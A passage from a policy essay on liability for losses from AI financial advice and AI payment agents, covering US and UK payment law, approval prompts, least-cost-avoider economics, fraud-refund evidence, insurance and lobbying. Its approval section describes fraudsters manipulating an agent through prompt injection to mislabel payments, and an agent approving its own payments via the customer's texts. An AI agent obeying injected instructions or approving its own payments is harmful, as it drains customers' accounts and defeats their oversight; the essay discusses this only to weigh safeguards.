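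That is an upper estimate for these three banks, because it assumes every dollar would start earning 3%. Customers need some of the money for bills, and many would never use an agent. If only a quarter of it earned 3%, the cost would be about $12 billion. Other banks would also lose cheap deposits, so the industry total could be higher. Slok was partly concerned about borrowers, because banks use these deposits to fund loans.

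The banks' behaviour fits both motives. A bank that cared only about deposits would have little reason to allow read-only access, which shows an agent how much cash is lying idle. American law does not currently force banks to allow it either. A 2024 CFPB rule would have required large banks to share data with services that customers authorise, but a court blocked enforcement and the CFPB is reconsidering the rule. On the other hand, the banks evidently don't object to software moving money as such. JPMorgan Chase is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, but has given no date for letting outside agents in.

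David Sacks, a technology investor, has argued for a safer way to give AI agents access to customers' accounts, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). He thinks most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing passwords, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. He points to American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Muse through an authorised link, limit what it can do and revoke its access. Sacks accepts read-only access as a sensible interim step.

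### Britain

British law gives the customer somewhat more protection. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, less up to £35 in some cases, and can't contract out of this duty. But a customer who is grossly negligent with login details can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an unregulated agent is gross negligence. Britain also has licensed companies that start payments from a customer's account without taking over the customer's identity. If one of them makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company. Banks must also usually reimburse people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000,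 but it is unclear whether this covers a tricked agent. In *Banks want AI to manage your money*, the consumer lawyer Dunham imagines an agent that is told to move £5,000 but moves £50,000. He thinks the outcome could depend on the permissions the customer gave, how the bank authenticated the payment and what went wrong.

### Would approving each payment solve the problem?

Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which would put a human, the customer, back in the loop. PYMNTS reports that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase, which fits the answers in the Mills survey.

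Approval would help most with the first of the three cases. A customer who meant to pay $500 would see the mistake in a message reading "Pay $5,000 to Smith Roofing?" She can check this more easily than pension advice, because she only has to compare one number with what she asked for. Under EU rules, a customer's approval of an online payment normally covers one amount and one payee already, so approval for €500 can't release €5,000.

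Customer approval is less reliable when a fraudster has manipulated the agent. If the agent writes the approval message, the fraudster can make it describe the payment as the roofer's bill. The message has to come from the bank and show where the money is really going. Even then, the fraudster may have opened an account under a name close to the roofer's. Approval would stop a thief with a leaked password only if it required something the thief didn't have, such as the customer's phone. It would also fail if the customer had given the agent access to her text messages, since the agent could then approve its own payments.

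Approval also changes who pays, because a customer who has tapped "yes" to a $5,000 payment can hardly claim that she didn't authorise it. The bank would have a record of her consent to that exact payment, which is better evidence than a general clause in an online agreement. Approval would prevent some losses but make the rest harder for her to recover, including those where she tapped without reading.

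The more often the bank asks a customer to approve payments, the more likely she is to approve them without reading. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers "approve goals, not every click", as Realtid reports. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month, of which 36 are regular bills under $300 to companies the customer has paid before. If the bank asked only about the other four, the customer would have a reason to read each message. A spending cap could cover the regular bills.

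Transfers between accounts in the customer's own name are a good candidate for exemption from approval. If the agent moves ten times too much into her savings account, she still has the money and can usually move it back, as long as the bank has checked that the account is hers. But banks could also lose cheap deposits through these transfers. A bank that required approval for every one while its own tool moved cash automatically would have trouble justifying the difference on security grounds.

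Limits like these work only if the bank knows that an agent is giving the instruction. Hunton suggests that banks consider giving agents their own route into an account, with separate permissions and limits for each agent. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when an agent is acting for a customer. With a separate login for the agent, the bank could refuse its $5,000 payment while still accepting the same payment from the customer. The bank could also see which of them sent the money, and cut the agent off as soon as the customer asked.

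## Who should bear the loss?

Today a firm usually pays for bad advice from its own AI assistant, while customers usually bear the losses from general-purpose chatbots. Several American banks want customers to bear the losses from outside AI agents too. Economists start from the idea that the law should put a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. When a firm's own AI gives bad advice, that is usually the firm.

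### Five positions

Some scholars favour strict liability, under which a firm pays for its AI's mistakes however careful it was. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems with dogs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* They liken a low-risk chatbot with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and say the chatbot's owner should put its mistakes right and compensate anyone it harms. Many tort scholars reach a similar conclusion because victims could rarely prove carelessness when outsiders can't see how an AI arrived at its answer, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Applied to financial advice, strict liability would cover losses from wrong advice, not every investment that falls in value.

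Others would make a firm pay only if it was at fault, as English law generally does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, said in July 2026 that people normally bear their own losses if nobody else was at fault, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*. The taskforce was describing the law, not recommending a policy, but it concluded that English law is generally well equipped for AI. The best argument for a fault rule is that a firm that has taken every sensible precaution has nothing left to improve, so making it pay would mainly raise its prices.

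A third option is to divide the loss among those who contributed to it. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, to trace responsibility through the choices people made about an AI system's goals, its training, where a company deployed it, what the user asked and how the company monitored it. Colorado has adopted a narrower version. From January 2027, in discrimination cases over important automated decisions, its courts will divide fault between the AI developer and the company that used the system.

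Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that no one, including an AI developer, should escape responsibility by saying that the machine acted on its own (Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*). They would not put the whole loss on developers. The practical case for developer liability is that one correction to a model protects everyone who uses it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

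The remaining position is that customers should bear the loss if the provider has warned them. American banks have taken this position on outside agents, and chatbot developers' terms are much the same. In its favour, an adult who understands the risk may sensibly accept it in return for a free tool, especially if the alternative is no advice at all. But warnings don't seem to change much, and the one in the Bayreuth experiment had no measurable effect.

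According to National Law Review, Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, proposes stronger safeguards for shopping agents, including independent audits, labels like those on food, protection against agents that favour their makers' interests, and an off switch. These would help customers make a real choice, but none would determine who pays when an audited agent still makes a mistake.

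### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. His work gave economists the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) describes someone who spends an amount *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Spending beyond that level costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

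Suppose a mistake in AI advice has a 0.5% chance of happening and would cost a customer £10,000. The figures in this example are invented.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | 0.5% | £50 | £50 |
| The firm | £8 | 0.1% | £10 | £18 |
| The customer | £60 | 0.2% | £20 | £80 |

The firm's £8 might pay for software that drafts a recommendation only after someone has entered every fee. The customer's £60 might pay for an hour with an independent adviser. If the customer is liable, she compares £80 with £50 and sensibly does nothing, so the cost stays at £50. If the firm is liable, it compares £18 with £50 and spends the £8. Among 100,000 customers, the number who suffer the loss falls from 500 to 100, and the total cost falls from £5 million to £1.8 million. Even if the firm passed on the whole £18 in its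 prices, customers would be £32 better off on average.

One objection is that customers and firms could reach this result by themselves. Shavell's basic model assumes that the two sides are strangers, like a driver and a pedestrian, whereas a bank and its customer have a contract. A bank could advertise its safer assistant and charge £8 for it. But this would work only if customers could tell an assistant with a 0.5% error rate from one with a 0.1% rate, and hardly any can, although the bank can find out by testing.

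That difference in knowledge matters under the test Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed in their 1972 article *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. They argued that a court can ask which side was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court needn't work out the ideal precaution itself. On that test, too, the firm should bear the loss from its own AI advice.

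### Why not pay only for fault?

In Shavell's model, a fault rule can work just as well. If a court knows that the £8 precaution is the right one, it will find any firm that skipped it careless, so the firm will spend the £8. The total cost is still £18, but the customer now bears the remaining £10 of expected loss.

Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under a fault rule it also has to work out what the firm should have done and what it actually did. Shavell points out that a fault rule gives a firm no reason to take precautions that a court can't observe.

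This matters when people approve AI output. Suppose the firm could instead have an adviser sign each letter after a quick look, which costs £2 and cuts the chance of a loss only to 0.4%. The total cost is £42, including £40 of expected loss. If a court accepts the signature as reasonable care, the firm will choose it over the £8 software, because customers bear the £40. If the firm has to pay for every mistake, it will choose the software.

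This is a real risk, because it is easier to show a court a signature than the quality of a review. Mondaq's *AI Liability*, a summary of the taskforce's statement, lists human oversight among the practical safeguards that may matter in disputes over AI. A court could disregard a token signature, as the judge in the Cigna case was willing to do, but the customer would first have to find out how little the reviewer did.

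Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that fault rules also do little to limit how much of a risky activity takes place. Suppose an AI service is worth £14 to each customer but causes £10 of expected losses even after the firm spends £8 on proper care. It costs more than it is worth, so nobody should offer it. Under a fault rule, the firm can still sell it for £9 to customers who don't know about the expected losses. Under strict liability, the firm would have to charge at least £18 and would find no buyers.

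Shavell's 1980 article deliberately leaves out fairness, legal costs and people's dislike of risk. Accounting for dislike of risk strengthens the case against leaving losses with customers, since a £10,000 loss can ruin a customer's retirement but hardly shows in a large bank's accounts. Legal costs probably strengthen that case too when claims are small, because a customer who has lost a few thousand pounds can't afford to prove how a bank tested its software. Strict liability would bring more claims, though each should be simpler to settle.

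Under strict liability, somebody would still have to decide whether the advice was wrong, which is harder for a pension recommendation than for a misquoted fee. The suitability rules already give ombudsmen and courts a standard for this, so strict liability would change less in regulated advice than elsewhere.

### When the customer could have prevented it

Sometimes the customer can prevent a loss more cheaply than the bank can. In another invented example, a borrower tells a bank's AI mortgage assistant that she earns £55,000, which includes a bonus she won't receive again. The assistant recommends a loan she can't afford, and she eventually loses £10,000. Suppose mistakes about income create a 0.5% chance of such a loss. If the borrower spends £1 of her time checking a payslip, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the check plus the remaining expected loss comes to £11. If the bank has to contact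 her employer to get the same reduction, the contact costs £15 and the total is £25.

If the bank always paid in full, the borrower would have little financial reason to check the payslip. Shavell's solution is to combine strict liability with a defence that frees the injurer from paying if the victim failed to take reasonable care. Another version, comparative negligence, divides the loss when both sides were careless. A court that found the borrower 25% at fault would award her £7,500.

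In Shavell's model, reducing the borrower's compensation and refusing it both lead everyone to take the right care, as long as courts set the right standards, so we can't choose between them on economic grounds alone. In practice, courts make mistakes, and banks and customers often both fall short, which is a good reason to prefer a reduction. If the borrower lost all her compensation over one slip, the bank would have less reason to ask a follow-up question when her answer looked odd.

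The answer can also change with technology. In this example, if the bank could confirm her income from account data for 50p, with the same reduction in risk, its total would be £10.50 and it would become the cheaper preventer. A customer who lies differs from one who makes a mistake, because telling the truth costs nothing and only she knows the figure is false.

By the same reasoning, a customer should not be considered at fault for skipping a precaution that costs more than the losses it would prevent. Failing to pay £60 for a second opinion on the firm's advice should therefore not reduce her compensation, but ignoring a clear message stating the exit fee in pounds might.

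The idea of a single least-cost avoider is also a simplification. Shavell notes that it assumes either side could prevent the accident alone by taking one particular step. Often both sides can reduce the risk, and with AI agents there are at least three parties. The table gives a rough judgement of who could most cheaply prevent some of the mistakes described in earlier sections.

| Mistake | Probable cheapest preventer | Reason |
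|---|---|---|
| A firm's assistant leaves out a fee | The firm | It can make the fee a required figure |
| A customer misstates her income | The customer, unless the firm can check automatically | She has the payslip |
| An outside agent sends $5,000 instead of $500 | The agent's maker | It can make the agent confirm amounts, while the bank sees a valid login |
| An agent's maker leaks a password | The agent's maker | It controls how it stores passwords |
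| A general-purpose chatbot invents a tax rule | The AI developer | One correction can reach every user |

The banks therefore have a point about outside agents, since they can't cheaply prevent an agent from misreading its owner's request, at least until agents have their own logins. But that doesn't mean the customer should bear the loss, because she can't improve the agent either. Her responsibility is to set a sensible spending limit and read the message that asks her to approve a payment. The law could make the bank refund her and then let it recover the money from the agent's maker. Britain already does this when a licensed company starts an unauthorised payment.

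### Would firms raise prices or withdraw?

Opponents of strict liability predict that firms will charge more or stop offering AI advice. The best available evidence comes from Britain's rule on refunds for people tricked into making bank transfers, which took effect in October 2024. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, but they can deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from customers who did not take enough care.

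The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned an evaluation of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these frauds was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, roughly £1 for every adult in Britain. Their total refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount.

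The pattern fits Calabresi's theory fairly well. Receiving firms had little financial reason to stop criminals from opening accounts until the rule made them liable for half of each refund. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of that gap would probably have appeared anyway, since unusually bad figures tend to improve. Frontier Economics also had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. However, firms told its researchers that the rule had prompted or accelerated many of their new controls.

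Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that firms had left the market or that fewer had entered it. Most firms could absorb the cost, though the burden was uneven. For one firm, the increase in refunds equalled 2.6% of revenue. Large firms called the costs manageable but said they had less money left for new products. The evaluation did not measure whether customers paid higher prices.

Industry critics call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" (Payment Expert, *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’*, 2026). Fraud fell, which suggests that the scheme does more than move money around, but its net gain could be small. Frontier Economics first estimated the gain at £17 million to £29 million a year. It then added £18 million for frauds that victims had not yet reported and subtracted £39 million for the growth in international scams, which the scheme doesn't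 cover. This gave a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

The value of international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and stakeholders thought that criminals had moved partly to payments outside the rule. This suggests a similar risk for AI advice. If banks alone had to pay for bad AI advice, they might make their assistants more cautious or switch them off, and customers might turn to general-purpose chatbots that offer no compensation. A bank can remove a chatbot much more easily than it can stop offering payments, so the British evidence probably understates the risk of withdrawal.

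That is as much a reason to impose similar liability on both kinds of adviser as a reason not to impose it on banks. In the invented example, the protected assistant costs customers £18, while the unprotected one appears to be free but carries £50 of expected losses. Customers who don't know about those losses will mistakenly choose the unprotected assistant.

### Would customers grow careless?

Customers may take less care if someone else pays for their losses, but British data show little sign of this so far. In the first 18 months of the refund rule, firms refused 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The share was 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier Economics found that customers who falsely claimed to be victims accounted for 0.2% of claims.

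These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The share of refused claims depends on how strictly firms apply the test, and one firm refused more than a quarter of its claims while others refused none. Firms also said the test was hard to use even when they doubted that a customer had been careful, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Most importantly, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and people who haven't heard of a refund can't become careless because of it.

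The Payment Systems Regulator can fairly say that there is no evidence of reckless behaviour, but it may be too early to expect any. With AI advice, customers could be careless by accepting a recommendation without reading it. The Bayreuth experiment suggests that many already do something close to this without any promise of compensation, so compensation may not make them much less careful. Reducing compensation when customers are clearly at fault, and leaving them with a small part of each loss, would preserve some reason to be careful.

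### Can firms insure against AI mistakes?

Nguyen and colleagues quote the California judge Roger Traynor's classic 1944 argument for strict liability, that a maker can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among its customers as part of the price. The argument depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover, and some now exclude AI.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. One industry figure expected 95% of insurers to adopt such exclusions immediately, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that interest in exclusions was growing, but that some insurers might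 charge an extra premium instead. Jones Day (2026) notes that some existing policies may still cover losses involving AI.

General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so Verisk's exclusion matters less for bad financial advice than the headlines suggest. Errors and omissions insurance covers professional mistakes that cost a client money. The insurer Berkley has added an "absolute" AI exclusion to its version, which Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe as removing cover for any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. An adviser with that policy who signed an AI-drafted letter could have to pay the whole of a claim over it, personally or through the firm.

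Munich Re now offers cover for AI losses, and so does the start-up Armilla in partnership with Lloyd's of London, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Firms can therefore insure some AI losses, but a small adviser may find the cover expensive or hard to get.

Insurers have one good reason for caution, because a single AI fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance a year of losing £10,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or £100,000. If one fault in a shared model affects everybody, the insurer faces a 0.1% chance of paying £100 million. The average cost is the same, but only a large insurer could survive the £100 million payout. This supports limiting each firm's cover and having a compensation scheme for customers of firms that fail, but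 it doesn't show that customers are better placed to bear the loss.

Mark Geistfeld of New York University argues against strict liability, saying its supporters ignore how much it would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. His argument concerns physical injuries, for which many people already have health insurance that can pay without a lawsuit. Few people have insurance against bad financial advice, so his objection is weaker there.

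### Blame for the person who approved

A firm that has a person oversee an AI system also has someone to blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Attention centred more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

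In the weak pension process described earlier, the adviser with 30 letters to clear is in the crumple zone. His employer chose the software, set the workload and hid the original document behind a summary. A disciplinary hearing might still conclude that he should have noticed the missing fee. The firm would have to compensate the client, but it could treat the mistake as one adviser's failure and leave the process unchanged.

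English law may encourage claimants to blame employees too. Vicarious liability can make an employer responsible for an employee's wrongful acts, including those committed while using AI. The taskforce says that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. A customer suing for negligence may therefore find it easier to accuse the adviser who signed than to show what was wrong with the firm's system, although she can also accuse the firm itself of negligence.

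Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite approach, in which courts would treat an AI system like an employee and add its share of the blame to the company that deployed it. A company would then gain no legal advantage from replacing staff with software. The team's November 2026 experiment suggests that American jurors wouldn't always assign blame this way on their own.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which generative AI contributed to a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

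About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, producing 97 verdicts in which it had some share of the fault. In 71 of these (73%), the deployer did not take over the AI's whole share, and the victim, the user or both ended up with more blame. That total includes verdicts in which participants spread the AI's share in proportion to everyone's existing blame, which seems a reasonable way to divide it. On a stricter measure that allows for this, blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), or about 7% of all verdicts in the experiment.

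The stricter measure is fairer, but it may still be a little high, because some people would change their figures if asked twice. The participants also worked alone, while real jurors discuss a case. None of the four cases involved a bank or an insurer.

The consequences could still be worse in finance. In the experiment the victim and the user were different people, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice and loses money is both. Three participants gave the same first verdict on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies their second verdicts to a customer who was both victim and user and lost $10,000.

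| How the participant reassigned the AI's 15% | Customer's combined share | Compensation if the law reduces it in proportion | Compensation in a state that bars claims above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 45% | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| In proportion to existing shares | 53% | $4,700 | $0 |
| More to the victim and user, less to the deployer | 70% | $3,000 | $0 |

Jurors might not judge one customer the way they would judge two separate people, so these sums only illustrate the danger. Many American states bar claims once the victim's share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%, so a modest shift in blame there could leave the customer with no compensation.

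Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, which lets a victim collect the full award from any one of them. This helps when the user has no money. They also tested whether jurors who knew about such rules would invent fault to help a victim. They showed participants how the percentages of fault they assigned affected the payout, and only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a legal threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. But joint and several liability would do little for a customer who is also the user, because any blame shifted to her reduces her award.

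### The American Law Institute's project

American judges may eventually get guidance from the American Law Institute, an influential private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It began work on principles for civil liability for AI in October 2024. Geistfeld leads the project, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale now works with him. The Institute usually restates existing case law, but Geistfeld said at the launch that there was too little case law on AI to restate. The principles will therefore address mainly legislatures, government agencies and private organisations, according to the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though courts can use them too.

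The project covers many of the questions that arise in finance, including whether AI is a product or a service, how to prove what caused a harmful answer, and how to divide liability among the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the firms that connect it to other systems and the end user. Geistfeld discussed these questions in a May 2026 podcast for consumer finance lawyers, which Mondaq's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* summarises. The Institute's advisers met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft.

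However, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Neither it nor the EU's new product liability directive covers a customer who loses her savings because of an AI's advice. This limit is understandable, because courts have long been reluctant to award damages for financial losses alone, and a single careless statement can reach an unlimited number of people. But a bank knows who its customers are and has agreed to serve them, so the concern about numbers applies much less to its own assistant than to a public chatbot. The Institute says it will consider later whether AI needs a broader approach.

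## Are providers lobbying to move the loss to customers?

Many of the rules on who pays for AI's mistakes in finance have not been written or tested, so banks, AI developers and their trade bodies have good reason to lobby lawmakers and regulators to make, change or drop rules. Companies can also write their own contract terms without anyone's approval, or go to court over existing rules. Successful lobbying can matter more than either, because one statute can make a harsh contract term enforceable or void for every customer at once.

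The written record contains almost no requests to make customers bear the loss. American bank lobbyists have mostly asked officials to wait or to drop a proposed protection. American law already makes customers bear the loss from many of their agents' mistakes, so waiting often has the same effect as a new rule against customers. The boldest proposals would protect AI developers and put the loss first on the professionals who use AI.

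### What American banks have asked for

In January 2025 the CFPB proposed interpreting the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to also protect payments made with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, and some credit card reward points. The American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade body for US banks, asked the bureau's new leadership to withdraw the proposal, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA asks CFPB to nix proposal to regulate stablecoin, credit card rewards* (2025). The ABA called the proposal too simplistic and broad, complained that the bureau had not weighed the costs and benefits, and wanted Congress to act first. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

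The ABA's published objections don't mention AI, and one set of rules may not suit both stablecoins and reward points. But the outcome affects people who use AI agents. Suppose an agent's maker leaks a password and a thief uses it to take $5,000 in stablecoins from a customer's digital wallet. Under the wider reading, a customer who reported the theft promptly would have lost at most $50. Without it, she may have to rely on whatever protection the wallet company's terms offer.

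Nine months later another trade body described the same gap as a danger to customers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower costs may send payments over new networks, including stablecoin networks, that lack the protections of card payments. The paper followed a two-day meeting of banks, payment companies, Google, regulators and consumer groups in Washington in autumn 2025.

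The association acknowledges that customers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make" and that those mistakes could be costly. It calls the rule about shared passwords a "trap" in its list of legal gaps. Yet it concludes that immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary, and suggests that the industry could write private rules instead. It also concedes that consumers could have little recourse if harm occurs before new rules are in place.

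Private rules have a good precedent. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, which is more than the law requires. But the networks made that promise after Congress had already set limits on customers' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Banks have also tended to go further when officials pressed them. In 2023, after criticism from Congress and the CFPB, the banks behind the payment service Zelle began refunding some victims of impostors. Digital Transactions (2026) cites Zelle as an example of how public pressure can change assumptions about who should pay.

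Participants also suggested new duties, including state licences for AI companies, a ban on payments from shops that want an agent to favour them, and certification of safe agents. Nearly all of these would fall on the makers of agents, and none would specifically require a bank to refund a customer whose agent made a mistake. Only a "distinct minority" of participants wanted legislation. The association didn't attribute comments to individuals, so we can't tell whether the consumer groups were in that minority.

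Whether waiting helps the banks depends on what the current law means, and bank lawyers disagree. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reads the law as presuming that a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent her login details, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. Lande thinks that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability. A bank that agreed with Goodwin would gain by leaving the law alone, while one that agreed with Lande should want Congress to change it soon. The trade bodies' patience fits Goodwin's reading better, though they may just expect Congress to do nothing.

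### Private conversations and public warnings

Bank executives have also spoken to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, about the rapid growth in customers using agents, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Paypers. The Financial Times relied on one person familiar with the discussions, and the Fed declined to comment. According to the same report, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents, and officials thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong.

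These contacts show that the banks raised the subject, but not what they asked for. American lobbying disclosures are unlikely to reveal that, because companies that employ lobbyists must report what they spend and which issues they raise, but not the outcome they want. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying doesn't have to register.

In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster asked Paige Pidano Paridon, a witness from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, whether Congress should address payments that an AI agent wasn't authorised to make. She did not say who should pay, but replied that Congress and regulators should carefully consider what happens in such cases and to whom an institution owes its duties, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

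In November the institute went further and wrote that agents shouldn't yet have access to bank accounts. Its main reason was prompt injection, in which a fraudster hides instructions in something the agent reads. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that the institute judged the agents' defences "not nearly good enough". Keeping agents out would prevent losses instead of moving them to customers, but it would also protect the banks' cheap deposits.

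The institute's warning could even help a customer in court, because it describes the fraudster as the one who empties the account. A bank that accepts this description would be less convincing if it then argued that the customer had authorised the payment herself.

The institute and the ABA have also asked the government's AI standards body for voluntary guides and a "nutrition label" for agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*. The guides would help a bank identify which system is acting, what it is allowed to do and what records exist. Customers need the same records when they dispute a payment, but voluntary guides would give them no right to see those records.

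A pending rule on data sharing may matter more than any of these statements. Bank trade groups sued to stop the CFPB's open banking rule on the day the bureau issued it in 2024. In August 2026 the bureau sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, according to Hunton. Open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. The rule doesn't allocate losses, but it could lead agents to use their own connections, which would make it easier to show who made a payment.

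### What British firms have asked for

Leaving the existing rules alone has a different effect in Britain, where those rules protect customers better. TheCityUK told the Mills Review that customers should keep their regulated protections even when an AI system comes between them and the firm. It asked for clarity on how liability divides between a regulated firm and its AI suppliers. It also asked for "same service, same regulation", so that unregulated companies offering something like financial advice would face comparable rules. That would help its members compete, and it would help the customer who bought the derivative on a general-purpose chatbot's recommendation, who now has almost no protection.

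Some of its other requests could weaken protection a little. It wants supervisors to tolerate "inevitable error" and to consider how little bargaining power firms have over the largest technology suppliers. A supervisor can reasonably accept that no AI system is perfect, because punishing a firm and compensating its customer are separate decisions. Tolerating errors would harm customers only if the same leniency also applied to refunds. For example, the FCA could choose not to fine a bank that had tested its assistant properly, and the ombudsman could still order the bank to repay the customer.

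TheCityUK also wants fewer pop-ups and mandatory warnings, arguing that cluttered apps drive people towards unregulated chatbots. The warning in the Bayreuth experiment made no measurable difference, so customers might lose little from having fewer. But specific warnings, such as a message stating an exit fee in pounds, should stay.

British firms have lobbied more directly over redress in the past. When the FCA designed the Consumer Duty, it asked whether customers should be able to sue firms for breaching it. Consumer groups generally supported the idea, firms mostly opposed it, and the FCA decided against it. Customers can still use the ombudsman, so the decision matters most to those whose claims exceed the ombudsman's limit.

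### Bills that would protect AI developers

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect an AI developer from lawsuits over its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and its known limits, and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, or cases where a member of the public used a chatbot directly.

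The weak pension process shows how this lets human approval protect the developer. If the client sued over the missing exit fee, the developer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it because a professional had used the tool. The protection depends on the adviser's status and the developer's published documents, so a hurried signature would protect the developer as much as a careful review would. The law would then formalise the adviser's existing position in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

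The client could still claim against the adviser's firm, so in most cases the bill would not reduce her compensation unless the firm couldn't pay in full. For example, 500 clients might lose $6,000 each, or $3 million in total, while the firm and its insurer have only $1 million. If a court ordered the developer to pay 40% of the loss, or $1.2 million, each client would get $4,400. If the bill protected the developer, each would get $2,000. The 40% is optimistic, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. Even so, the firm would lose a possible way to recover money, and insurers are already excluding some AI losses from advisers' policies.

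Lummis defends the bill by arguing that professionals should remain responsible for their own advice and need better information about the tools they use. This is persuasive when the advice doesn't suit the client, because the adviser knows the client and the developer doesn't. It is much weaker when the tool invents a tax rule, because the developer can correct that error for every user at once. It is weakest when the tool leaves something out, because reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. A narrower bill could shield developers from liability only for errors that a professional with the client's file could reasonably have caught.

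The RISE Act went to a Senate committee and has not become law. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Lummis is leaving the Senate at the same time, so another senator would have to bring it back.

OpenAI backed a separate bill in Illinois to limit developers' liability, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. That bill concerned disasters on the scale of mass deaths, so it would not affect somebody with a bad pension transfer. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead let people sue AI developers under product liability rules and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Congress has not passed it.

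### The European Union's AI Liability Directive

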